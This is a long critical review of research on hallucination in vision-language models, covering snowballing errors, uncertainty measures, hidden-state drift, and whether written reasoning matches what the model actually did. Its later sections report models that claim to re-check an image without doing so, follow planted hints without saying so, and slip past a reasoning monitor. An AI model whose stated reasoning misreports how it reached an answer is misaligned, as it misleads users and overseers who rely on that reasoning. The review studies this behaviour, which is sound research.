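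The added sentences don't separate the two explanations, because they leave the model fewer new things to describe but also put more text before every word of the response. If the risk depended on the total amount of text, errors would also come earlier in the response. An equally long prompt about something else would have tested this. Cropping is the better manipulation because it adds no text, but it also cuts objects in half, which could make errors more common throughout the response and so pull their average position towards the middle. The score is also relative, so an object at token 40 scores 0.4 in a 100-token response and 0.5 in an 80-token one.

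Another of their results fits the idea that the scene itself suggests the false objects. When they used five different prompts to get descriptions of each picture, only about 30% of hallucinations were objects that appeared in a single response. This figure counts an object once for every response that contains it, so repeated objects weigh more. If six false objects appear once, two appear twice and two appear five times, the single appearances are 6 of 20 mentions but 6 of 10 objects. Common objects such as chairs would also recur by chance. Still, errors from accumulated random slips should not recur this often under different prompts.

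Zhang, Bai and colleagues (April 2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, looked at a finer scale. They divided 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B into short descriptive segments, using delimiters in the text, and computed how often a word at each position was hallucinated:

$$R(k, j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H_{i,k,j}$$

Here $H_{i,k,j}$ is 1 if caption $i$ has a hallucinated word at position $j$ of segment $k$, and $m$ is the number of captions. The rate peaked at the start of each segment and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it peaks there because the model has to pick something new to describe and find it in the picture.

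This rate is per caption, not per object named, so it can be higher simply because more objects are named. Suppose that in 100 captions, the first third of a segment contains 60 object names, 6 of them wrong, and the last third contains 20, 2 of them wrong. The rates are 6% and 2%, but one name in ten is wrong in both places. A segment such as "a bicycle leaning against the wall" names its new object early, so some of the peak probably reflects word order.

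The same captions show how slowly errors increased from one segment to the next. The average rise was 0.35 percentage points. Because this is an average of successive differences, the middle terms cancel, and with $C_k$ for the hallucination rate of segment $k$ it equals

$$\frac{C_N - C_1}{N-1}$$

A rise of 0.35 points per step adds up to about 3.2 points over ten segments. Hallucinations can peak within segments and still rise slowly from one segment to the next. The rise by itself doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones, since the easiest objects usually come first.

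Zhang and colleagues also intervened at the start of segments. Their method tries several likely first tokens, scores the resulting phrases with a small image-text model, and applies a further correction if none is good enough. With five candidates, the share of hallucinated objects on the AMBER benchmark fell from 7.8% to 3.9%. With three it was around 7%, and with only the most likely token it was above 8%, no better than without the method. The choice of first word therefore matters a good deal, but picking the best of five phrases would probably help wherever they begin to differ. Testing a version that branches mid-segment would show whether the start matters more than other positions.

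### Snowballing

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment on whether a model that has already written something false will stick to it when the picture contradicts it. They built 4,973 conversations in which the model appears to have described a picture and then has to answer a question about it. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions to contradict the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, along with two controls.

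| Model | Question alone | After a false description | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.24 | 14.96 | 89.28 | 65.35 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94 | 20.03 | 87.77 | 74.60 |
| CogVLM | 75.17 | 2.63 | 93.20 | 74.68 |

The controls rule out context length as the main cause. An irrelevant exchange lowered LLaVA's score by about 6 points, whereas a false description lowered it by 56. The true description has the same form and place in the conversation as the false one, so the 74-point difference between their scores must come from their content. LLaVA switched to the planted answer on 78% of the questions it answered correctly on its own.

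The experiment does not control for position in the same way. The error is always in the first turn and the question in the second, so it can't show whether an error loses influence as more text comes between them. Most of the errors also came from ChatGPT, and a model might treat its own mistakes differently. A smaller preliminary study used errors that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had made themselves. On questions the models could answer correctly without the earlier text, more than 59% of their answers repeated the error.

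This experiment measures whether the model repeats an error, not whether errors multiply, as "snowballing" suggests. Every question is about the planted error, so the result shows that a false mention of a bicycle leads the model to confirm the bicycle, but not that it leads the model to add other false objects, such as a dog. Testing for the second effect would require correcting the first false object in a caption, letting the model continue, and counting errors about unrelated objects.

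Repetition is also not inevitable. GPT-4V fell only from 60.49% to 52.00%, and some of its replies corrected the description. Zhong and colleagues then changed how the other models weigh the conversation, by mixing in the scores the model gives when it sees only the image and the current question:

$$z = \alpha\, z(\text{image, question}) + (1-\alpha)\, z(\text{image, conversation, question})$$

The software sets $\alpha$ higher when the image strongly affects the answer. LLaVA's accuracy after a false description rose from 14.96% to 32.84%, while its accuracy on the question alone hardly changed. In these cases the model could get the answer from the image, but it had given the text more weight. This is the harmful kind of transfer described earlier, in which later steps rely on a misreading in the text instead of on the image.

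### Three stages of an answer

Xiong, Li and colleagues (March 2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, try to find the stage at which an answer went wrong. They instruct the model to describe the image briefly and then answer "Yes" or "No". The description should follow from the image, and the answer from the description. They measure each stage with one number.

The first, perceptual entropy, concerns the evidence. Let $P_i$ be the total probability that the model gives to hedging words such as "probably" and "might" at token $i$ of the evidence, which has $n$ tokens:

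$$H_{\text{Evi}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P_i \log_2 P_i + (1-P_i)\log_2(1-P_i)\big]$$

Inferential conflict, the second, compares the probability of the answer $a$ with and without the image $v$, given the same written evidence $e$:

$$S_{\text{Conf}} = \log p(a \mid v, e) - \log p(a \mid e)$$

Decision entropy, the third, is the uncertainty between the two answers:

$$H_{\text{Ans}} = -\sum_{a \in \{\text{Yes},\, \text{No}\}} p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

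These definitions differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. The main text compares the hedging words with a list of factual ones, whereas the appendix uses the formula above and computes the last measure over the whole vocabulary.

In a hypothetical run, hedging words get 1% of the probability at every token of the evidence, so $H_{\text{Evi}}$ is 0.08 bits. The answer "No" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.05 without it, so $S_{\text{Conf}}$ is $\ln 12$, or about 2.5. "Yes" has a probability of 0.40 with the image, so $H_{\text{Ans}}$ is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

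Xiong and colleagues collect these three numbers for runs that ended in a correct answer, leaving out runs in which the evidence contradicts a "Yes". They then fit a density, made up of a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, to the remaining runs. A new run gets a high hallucination score if its numbers fall where the density is low.

Their main example is a picture of a cyclist and the question of whether it contains a motorcycle. Idefics2 wrote that a motorcycle was parked in the picture, and then concluded that the answer was "No". The answer is right, although the evidence is false and the conclusion contradicts it. For this picture there are four possible combinations:

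| Written evidence | Answer follows from it | Answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a cyclist and no motorcycle." | "No": right | "Yes": an inference error |
| "There is a motorcycle." | "Yes": an inherited error | "No": right, as with Idefics2 |

Two of the four end in the right answer, so scoring only the answer would miss the false motorcycle. This is a good reason to look at the stages separately, but it is not evidence that the three measures identify those stages.

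On the hardest object questions in POPE, the combined score reached an average AUROC of 0.858 across four models, compared with 0.791 for a supervised probe. However, the probe used one hidden state from just before the concluding sentence, while the combined score also used the probabilities of the answer itself and a second run without the image. Because of this difference in inputs, the gap is weak evidence that the improvement comes from following the stages.

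### Testing the premises

The first measure, perceptual entropy, is meant to capture unstable perception, but it depends only on the probability a model gives to hedging words such as "perhaps". A model split evenly between "motorcycle" and "bicycle", with no probability on hedging words, scores zero. In 1,000 captions, those with hallucinated objects had higher perceptual entropy for all four models. That may be partly because long captions, which have more room for errors, often end with guesses about what people might be doing.

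For the second measure, Xiong and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the written evidence is sufficient. Once it is there, the image should give the model no further information about the answer, so $I(A; V \mid E) = 0$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the answer $A$ and the image $V$ given the evidence $E$. They treat any direct flow of information from image to answer as a logical failure.

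But looking at the image again can be right. If the written evidence describes only a busy street, the model has to look again to decide whether the image contains a handbag. And when the evidence is false, only the image can correct it. The motorcycle case may well be an example, because a model that relied entirely on its written evidence would have answered "Yes". In the snowballing experiment, relying entirely on written evidence would mean repeating every planted error. A high inferential conflict shows that the answer depends on the image, but not whether that dependence is a mistake.

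The measure does not isolate the direct path from the image to the answer. The team computes the probability without the image by replaying the generation with the image removed, which also removes the image information held in the hidden states of the evidence words. Deleting only the visual tokens from the cache just before the answer would come closer to what the formula is meant to measure.

The last premise is the definition of hallucination as a high-surprisal event, meaning a run with a low probability under the model:

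$$I(\tau) = -\log P(\tau \mid v, q)$$

where $\tau$ is the generated text and $q$ the question. A false word can be highly probable, and under greedy decoding every word is the model's first choice. Length also matters, since 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, whether or not they are true. In any case, the hallucination score doesn't use this quantity. It is the surprisal of the three measurements under a density fitted to correct runs. Xiong and colleagues present the link between unusual geometry and high surprisal as a discovery, but they define unusual geometry as low probability under that density, so the link holds by definition.

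The team's own results count against the premise that hallucination is improbable by definition, since that would rule out confident hallucinations. In Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, hallucinated runs formed dense clusters that overlapped with those of correct runs, and the team calls these "confident lies". The AUROC was 0.776 for Qwen2-VL and 0.798 for DeepSeek-VL, compared with 0.910 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.947 for Idefics2. It is more accurate to say that only some models tend to be less certain when they hallucinate.

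### Drift between steps

Other researchers look for the start of an error in the hidden states themselves. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026), in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, measure how much the state at one layer changes from one decoding step to the next:

$$D_{l,t} = \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(h_{l,t}),\ \mathrm{softmax}(h_{l,t-1})\big)$$

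JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the image-replacement tests used to compare two predictions over words. Here, the softmax runs over the numbers inside a hidden state. These numbers don't represent probabilities of anything, and the softmax exaggerates the largest of them. A number that is 5 higher than another gets about 148 times its weight, so a few large entries can dominate the result.

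The drift was larger at hallucinated object words than at real ones, mainly in the middle-to-late layers. This is a correlation, and some drift is normal because consecutive states have to predict different words. A fair comparison would match hallucinated and real object words by their position in the caption and the kind of word before them.

Yu and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift. When it exceeds a threshold, their software moves the state part of the way back towards the previous one:

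$$\tilde h_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + \beta\,(\tilde h_{l,t-1} - h_{l,t})$$

Together with a similar correction between layers, this lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 47.6% to 28.2%. The captions also became about 11% shorter, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. The team also reports fewer hallucinated objects per token, but shortening could explain that too if the captions lost mainly their endings, where errors are most common. Comparing them with the original captions cut to the same length would show how much of the improvement remains. To show that drift causes hallucination, the team would also need a control that changes the states by the same amount in other directions.

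### Commitment to a false continuation

The most direct test of whether a model gets stuck in an error used a text-only model. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (April 2026), Akarlar sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated continuations. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", the former capital.

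The predictions in the two kinds of run were identical at the first step and usually differed sharply at the next. This follows largely from the set-up, though Akarlar describes it as immediate commitment. The first predictions must match because the prompt is the same, while later ones are based on different text because only one run contains "Yangon".

In the more informative replacement experiment, Akarlar took the hidden state at one layer and step of a hallucinated run, put it into a correct run of the same prompt, and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, 87.5% of the correct runs became hallucinated. Putting correct states into hallucinated runs corrected at most 33.3% of them. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor, a region of hidden states that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

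The 87.5% corruption rate and 33.3% correction rate are each the best of 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer, so they represent 21 and 8 trials. Averaged over all layers, corruption was 68.5% and correction 16.0%, still a large gap. But the individual rates are unstable. The layer and step that gave 87.5% corruption gave 58.3% in a later run of the same test, and correction there ranged from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar also reports that correction rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the replacement lasted four steps instead of one, and takes this as a sign that escape needs sustained effort. But a single-step replacement reached 33.3% in another run, so the rise may only reflect variation between runs.

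A bigger problem is that the controls cover only correction. Fresh samples from the prompts were correct 10.4% of the time, and the rest were hallucinated or impossible to classify. If these prompts usually lead to a hallucination anyway, many correct runs might have gone wrong after any disturbance, or with none. The missing baseline would come from continuing the correct runs without a replacement and, separately, with a state from another correct run. Even a real asymmetry could arise without an attractor, because damaging a computation is generally easier than repairing it.

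### Does "attractor" predict anything?

Cherukuri and Varshney give the idea a definition that can be tested. They average the hidden states of uninformative prompts such as "Hello" to get a reference state $\mu^{(l)}$ for each layer, and define a hallucination basin as a ball around it. States that enter the ball should stay in it through the following layers, and the output should no longer depend on the input. For the first property, each layer has to shrink the distance to the reference state by some factor $\alpha$ below 1:

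$$\|h^{(l+1)} - \mu^{(l+1)}\| \le \alpha\,\|h^{(l)} - \mu^{(l)}\|$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8, about a tenth of the distance would be left after ten layers. This describes a path through the layers within one pass, while Akarlar's attractor is supposed to hold a run over many decoding steps, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The theory also predicts that hallucinated and correct states separate clearly on factual questions and overlap on questions about common misconceptions. This held in Llama-3.2-1B, where the AUROC was 0.983 on factual questions and 0.741 on misconceptions. The order was reversed in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.571 and 0.944, and also in Mistral-7B. One of the theorems implies that correct states should be more spread out, relative to hallucinated ones, when a task has more valid answers. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite, with a ratio of 4.55 for factual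 questions and 1.45 for summaries, which have far more valid versions.

Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed correct states towards the centre of the hallucinated ones, which raised the probability of hallucination more than a push in a random direction did. But the method they describe gets that probability from a classifier trained to separate the two groups, so moving a correct state towards the hallucinated group would raise the probability whether or not a basin exists.

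So describing generation in terms of attractors can produce testable predictions, but the existing experiments either fail to confirm them or don't test them. A false continuation tends to persist, but this doesn't establish an attractor, because any language model continues from the words it has already written. A run that has named Yangon will go on to describe Yangon even if its hidden states aren't converging on anything.

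For vision-language models, the most useful prediction of the attractor account is that the output stops depending on the input. To test this, researchers could swap the image right after the false word "bicycle" in a caption, keep the earlier words and their stored states unchanged, and let the model generate the rest. They could then do the same after real objects at similar positions. If the false object leads the model into an attractor, the words that follow it should depend much less on the image than the words that follow a real object. If both depend on the image equally, the model has not entered an attractor.

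## Whether the written reasoning matches what the model did

Anyone who traces an error through written reasoning, from a misread number to a wrong total, assumes that the model used those steps. Users make the same assumption when they read the reasoning to judge whether to trust an answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer.

The written reasoning can differ from what the model did in two ways. It may mention an act that didn't take place, as when the model writes "let me check the figure" without checking it. It may also leave out the input that decided the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Reasoning that describes the picture incorrectly can still match what the model did. If a model misreads a bar as 40 and calculates with 40, its text is wrong about the chart but records the calculation accurately.

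We can usefully say that a model checks the figure if the words it writes after "checking the figure" depend on the image strongly enough to correct a mistake. The phrase cannot mean opening the image again, because an ordinary decoder can attend to the visual tokens at every step.

### Swapping the picture

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method named VisualSwap. The model first reasons about a picture and gives an answer. The researchers then add a sentence to its text, beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again", and at the same time replace the picture with a similar one that has a different answer. The model continues writing from there. In one pair, an angle is 60° in the first picture and 50° in the second. A model that checks the figure should notice the new angle and correct its answer.

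The test has 800 pairs, 200 from each of four benchmarks: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. Annotators used an image generator to change a detail that determines the answer. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time.

The team compared each model's accuracy after the swap with its accuracy when it had the replacement picture from the start. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was after the swap for the six models that come in both an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version.

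| Model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.9 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 20.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 19.9 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 27.0 | 42.4 |

The largest model, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-235B, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The paper is inconsistent about which picture the 88.8% refers to. In a separate comparison, 88.8% is the figure for the first picture and 84.4% is the figure for the replacement. But the paper also reports 675 correct answers out of 800 on the first picture, which is 84.4%, so the comparison's columns are probably reversed. The drop is at least 50 points with either figure.

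The other three of the 15 models are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two reasoning-trained models based on it. Their results show that reasoning training does not always make the problem much worse. The swap lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 19.3 points and OpenVLThinker-7B's by only 21.8, but it lowered VL-Rethinker-7B's by 29.3.

Shi and colleagues also report that larger models often do worse. Larger models' scores do often fall further after the swap, but mostly because they start higher. Among the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models, the 8 and 32 billion parameter versions scored the same after the swap, at 36.6%, and the 235 billion parameter version scored slightly lower, at 34.1%.

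The new picture had some effect on the models' answers. Of the 675 questions that Qwen3-VL-235B had answered correctly about the first picture, it changed to the correct new answer on 228. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of these.

### Not looking, or trusting the notes

The model may fail because it doesn't use the picture when it writes that it will check, or because it uses the picture but gives more weight to what it wrote earlier.

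The software processes the whole input again after the swap, so the model has complete visual tokens for the new picture. It also recomputes the hidden states of the earlier reasoning, which removes the information they had taken directly from the old picture. Only the written text still carries information from the old picture. If the model repeats the old answer, that text is enough to produce it.

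However, pictures don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on notes it has just made. Suppose a careful first reading is right 95% of the time and a quick second look is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the first reading by 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about two to one. So a model could reasonably keep the 60° in its notes even if a second look gave 50°.

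This defence is weaker when the two pictures have nothing in common, because even a brief look should reveal the change. In a further test, Shi and colleagues replaced the original with an unrelated image from another subject area and had a model judge whether each response mentioned or acted on the change. Responses from the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-235B did so in only 35.6% of cases, and those from its instruction-tuned version in 70.4%. A model might still detect the mismatch internally without showing it in the response. A probe trained to tell whether the text and the picture match would show how often that happens.

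The amount of earlier text also matters. On MathVerse, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-235B scored 96.5% with none of its earlier reasoning, 58.5% with the first quarter and 22.5% with all of it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the picture less as its reasoning gets longer. But longer reasoning also contains more values and conclusions from the old picture, which give the model more written evidence for the old answer. Testing whether length alone matters would require a control with unrelated filler.

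An artificial prompt is probably not the cause. Most of the models' ordinary responses contain phrases such as "wait", and when the team swapped the picture at one of these phrases instead, the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-235B scored 35.3%, about the same as before.

### When the user asks for the check

Shi and colleagues then had the user request the check. They ended the model's response after its reasoning and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." As before, they used the replacement image. They also tried prompting a check without a user's request, using either an empty user message or a warning inside the model's own response that began "[VERIFICATION REQUIRED] Image hash mismatch." The table gives Qwen3-VL's accuracy in percent.

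| Condition | 8B, instruction-tuned | 8B, reasoning-trained | 235B, instruction-tuned | 235B, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 69.1 | 76.0 | 81.1 | 88.8 |
| Swap, "let me check" | 46.6 | 36.6 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Swap, empty user message | 48.6 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| Swap, mismatch warning | 48.4 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 47.8 |
| Swap, user's instruction | 58.2 | 67.5 | 77.9 | 85.4 |

The user's instruction brought the largest reasoning-trained model almost back to its original score. The model can therefore read the new picture, even with a long text in its input, and reject its own earlier conclusions, so a lack of these abilities doesn't explain the failure.

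The empty message, the study's closest thing to a control with no words about checking, gave about the same scores as "let me check", so the phrase itself seems to add little. A neutral sentence in the same place, such as "let me continue", would be a cleaner comparison.

The instruction does not fully answer the objection about trusting notes. People usually ask for a second check when they suspect a mistake, so the request gives the model a new reason to doubt its notes. A model that trusts its notes by default and reconsiders them on request would produce this pattern. The mismatch warning is some evidence against that explanation, since it also gives a reason for doubt but raised the score only to 47.8%. However, the warning is odd text to find in a model's own reasoning, and the model may have ignored it.

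A further test could put the model's own sentence, "Wait, let me check the figure again", in a user message to show whether the speaker or the wording matters. Another could give the user's instruction when the picture has not changed, to show how many correct answers the model abandons just because someone asked.

The comparison also requires the full reasoning to remain in the input after the user's message, which is how Shi and colleagues describe their set-up. This is worth checking in any repetition, because the standard chat formats of some reasoning-trained models delete earlier reasoning when the user replies, and a model without that reasoning could easily give the new answer.

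Which explanation is right matters little to someone reading the output, because in either case a model's statement that it will check the figure is poor evidence that it has done a check that could correct a mistake.

### Attention during the check

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention. For 100 cases, they averaged the visual attention share over the 100 tokens before and after each kind of prompt, in four layers. These are the values for the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-235B, apparently in percent.

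| Layer | Before "let me check" | After | Before the user's instruction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

The team emphasises that at layer 55 the share rose by 2.21 after the user's instruction and by only 1.07 after "let me check". But much of that difference comes from the starting points. The levels afterwards are much closer, at 2.85 and 2.41, and at layer 57 they are nearly the same. Such a small difference in attention seems unlikely to explain, by itself, a 51-point difference in accuracy.

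The starting values are also puzzling. Both settings are supposed to contain the same image, question and text up to the end of the reasoning, and the causal mask prevents anything added later from changing the attention at those positions. The values before the two prompts should therefore be equal. They nearly are for the instruction-tuned version, at 1.42 and 1.34 in layer 55. For the reasoning-trained version, one is twice the other, so either the two settings differ in something besides the prompt or the averages cover different stretches of text.

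Tian and colleagues report that visual attention rises sharply after similar first-person phrases, which they inserted as focus prompts to counter visual forgetting. Their evidence is one MathVerse problem answered by Vision-R1, with attention averaged over all layers. They disagree with Shi and colleagues partly over how to describe the rise. In Shi and colleagues' data, the share of attention on the image at layer 55 rose by 79% after "let me check", which is small only compared with the effect of the user's instruction. Both studies suggest that the phrase draws some attention to the image but need not make the model revise its answer.

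When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image after the swap, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruction-tuned version. More attention to the image can therefore overcome some of the text's influence. The result doesn't show that low attention caused the failure, because strengthening the image's influence would help whatever had made it weak.

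Training a model to attend more to the image is less promising. Tian and colleagues rewarded a model during training for giving a high share of its attention to the image, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% without the reward. When they instead rewarded the model for correctly judging claims about the image, average accuracy rose to 56.0%.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) offers a related explanation. It found that attention in long reasoning goes disproportionately to the reasoning text, and suggests that this may limit visual reflection. It illustrates this with Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. As with other falling attention curves, some of the effect occurs because any growing text dilutes attention.

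More direct evidence comes from the true and false claims about the picture that Tian and colleagues used in training. Before that training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less accurately as its reasoning went on, approaching the 50% expected from guessing. The claims were unrelated to the question, so the model could not easily judge them from its own text. This supports the view that models become less able to read the picture as they reason, and don't merely rely more on their own text. However, the test did not include a comparison with filler text, and forcing a "yes" or "no" in the middle of an explanation can itself reduce accuracy.

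### Following a hint

Written reasoning can also hide which input decided the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this on the image-only version of MathVerse, where the model needs no information from the text prompt. They added a one-sentence hint for a wrong option to the prompt. The hint was presented as a professor's opinion, the user's own guess, a debugging message that seemed to leak the answer, or an exam solution obtained by bribery.

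Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The team kept only problems that the model got right in more than half of its attempts without the hint, so that following the hint could not simply reflect an inability to solve the problem. They measured the influence of the hint as its total effect:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=0)$$

Here $X$ is 1 if the hint is present, and $Y$ is 1 if the model chooses the option in the hint. Suppose a model chooses that option in 40% of answers with the hint and 5% of answers without it. The total effect is 0.35, so when the hint is present, it is responsible for at least 35 of every 40 answers that choose that option.

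The team tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion. All the hints except the debugging message consistently shifted answers towards the wrong option, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's guess. The researchers changed only the hint, so this is strong evidence of its effect. Deferring to a professor, like trusting one's notes, may be reasonable. The question here is whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that the model deferred.

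### Reading the influence from the text

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, to monitor the reasoning in one of two tasks. In hint detection, the monitor was given the hint and judged whether it had influenced the answer. In modality attribution, the monitor was not told of any hint and judged only whether the reasoning was based on the image.

The score is essentially the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, with a correction for answers that match the hint by chance. Sensitivity is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would score 0.72. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0.

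For the instruction-tuned models, the monitor did better at modality attribution than at hint detection. These models seldom mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning often contained visible contradictions. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, which was not among the options, and then chose 90°, the hinted answer. Hint detection failed because the text never referred to the hint, but in the modality task the monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the reasoning.

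Hint detection worked better for the reasoning-trained models, which mentioned the hint more often. But they surrounded it with long and mostly sound reasoning about the image, and when the monitor was not given the hint, it tended to judge that the answer was based on the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent reasoning can hide a model's reliance on text.

Their main example is less clear than that. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the picture, confirmed it with a second method, and then chose 6, openly giving as its reason that "the professor says" so. The monitor did not reject this reasoning, even though it was instructed to reject reasoning that abandons what the picture shows. The length of the text may have made the problem easier to miss.

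The reasoning also describes the hint incorrectly. According to the reasoning, the user told the model to follow the professor's answer, but the prompt only mentioned what the professor thought. So reasoning can identify the right influence and still be wrong about why it mattered.

A stronger monitor might catch more of these cases. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same in a limited check of one hint and two models, and InternVL3-38B scored lower. In practice, a monitor would usually have the full prompt, including anything that might act as a hint, but would not know which part to suspect, so its results would fall between those for the two tasks.

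### Influences that the text leaves out

A hint is easy to mention because it is a sentence. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also tested less obvious influences. They used 100 questions that ask which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, is closer to the camera. They altered each question in one of several ways, so that a cue pointed to the right answer in one version and to the wrong answer in the other. The influence of the cue is the accuracy gap:

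$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{cue points to the right answer}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{cue points to the wrong answer})$$

Textual cues included a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. Visual cues included a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects. For cues with a statistically significant gap, the team took the questions the model got right in the first version and wrong in the second. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue, mentioned but dismissed it, or did not mention it.

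Models trained with reinforcement learning, such as QVQ and Gemini 2.5, acknowledged the cue much more often than the others. Instruction-tuned models and those trained to imitate written reasoning effectively never acknowledged it, even when it had a large effect. The reinforcement-learning models acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones. They were also more likely to mention a cue that pointed to the wrong answer, perhaps because the conflict gave them something to explain.

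Some of these results concern text that may differ from the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini provides only a summary of its reasoning, and the researchers got Gemini's reasoning by prompting the model to write it in its answer.

The difference between visual and textual cues may also depend more on how obvious they are than on the type of input. A thicker box is easier to overlook than a sentence that gives the answer. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the same hints into the picture instead of the prompt, most had about the same influence and were about as easy to detect. The exception was the debugging message, which had a clear effect only in the picture.

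Balasubramanian and colleagues describe another warning sign, which they call inconsistent reasoning. In one case, a model wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and farther away than the door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The model never mentioned the cue. A contradiction like this shows that the stated argument cannot be the full explanation for the answer, although it doesn't identify the cause. The 55° example has the same form.

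Formatting can affect how often a model acknowledges an influence. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that hint detection improved for the instruction-tuned models without the usual chat formatting. They suggest that training on human feedback discourages models from mentioning hints, and that leaving out the formatting weakens this effect. If so, training can change what a model writes about an influence without removing the influence.

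### Whether the descriptions are true

Written reasoning about a picture also includes descriptions that anyone can check against the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured how often these descriptions are wrong. They use the term "visual faithfulness" for whether the text matches the image, which is a separate question from whether it matches the model's own process.

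Their method divides the reasoning into perception steps, which describe something in the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Claude 4 Sonnet writes a description of the image, labels each step, and judges whether each perception step is correct. The unfaithful perception rate is then

$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{perception steps that the image does not support}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

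On 300 responses, Claude's counts of perception steps correlated closely with those of two human annotators (0.93). The correlation was lower for steps with errors (0.69), so the rates are approximate.

Four reasoning-trained models with 7 billion parameters gave false descriptions in 6.9% to 11.8% of their perception steps on MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that models often miss. ThinkLite-VL, one of the four, was also tested on MMEvalPro and HallusionBench, where its rates were 13.4% and 22.0%. If responses have three perception steps each and errors are independent, a rate of 13.4% means that 35% of responses contain at least one false description.

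These rates are weak evidence of whether the answers are right. ThinkLite-VL had a lower error rate when describing images on MMVP (8.4%) than on MMEvalPro (13.4%), but it answered only 35.0% of the MMVP questions correctly, compared with 78.7% on MMEvalPro. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and a single false description may matter a lot or not at all. A model can also describe everything correctly except the one detail that decides the answer.

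Uppaal and colleagues then tried to correct the descriptions during generation. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looked for the first false perception step. The original model was told to rewrite that step based on the image, with up to three attempts, and continued from the new version. It corrected 3,315 of the 5,532 steps that needed rewriting and failed on the other 2,217, even though it had been told which step was wrong.

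These corrections reduced errors in the models' descriptions but did not consistently improve their answers. ThinkLite-VL's error rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. When the team used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to find the errors, the error rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. MMVP has 300 questions, so the model answered 14 more correctly in the first case and 9 fewer in the second. OpenVLThinker's accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%, although its error rate dropped from 11.8% to 2.3%.

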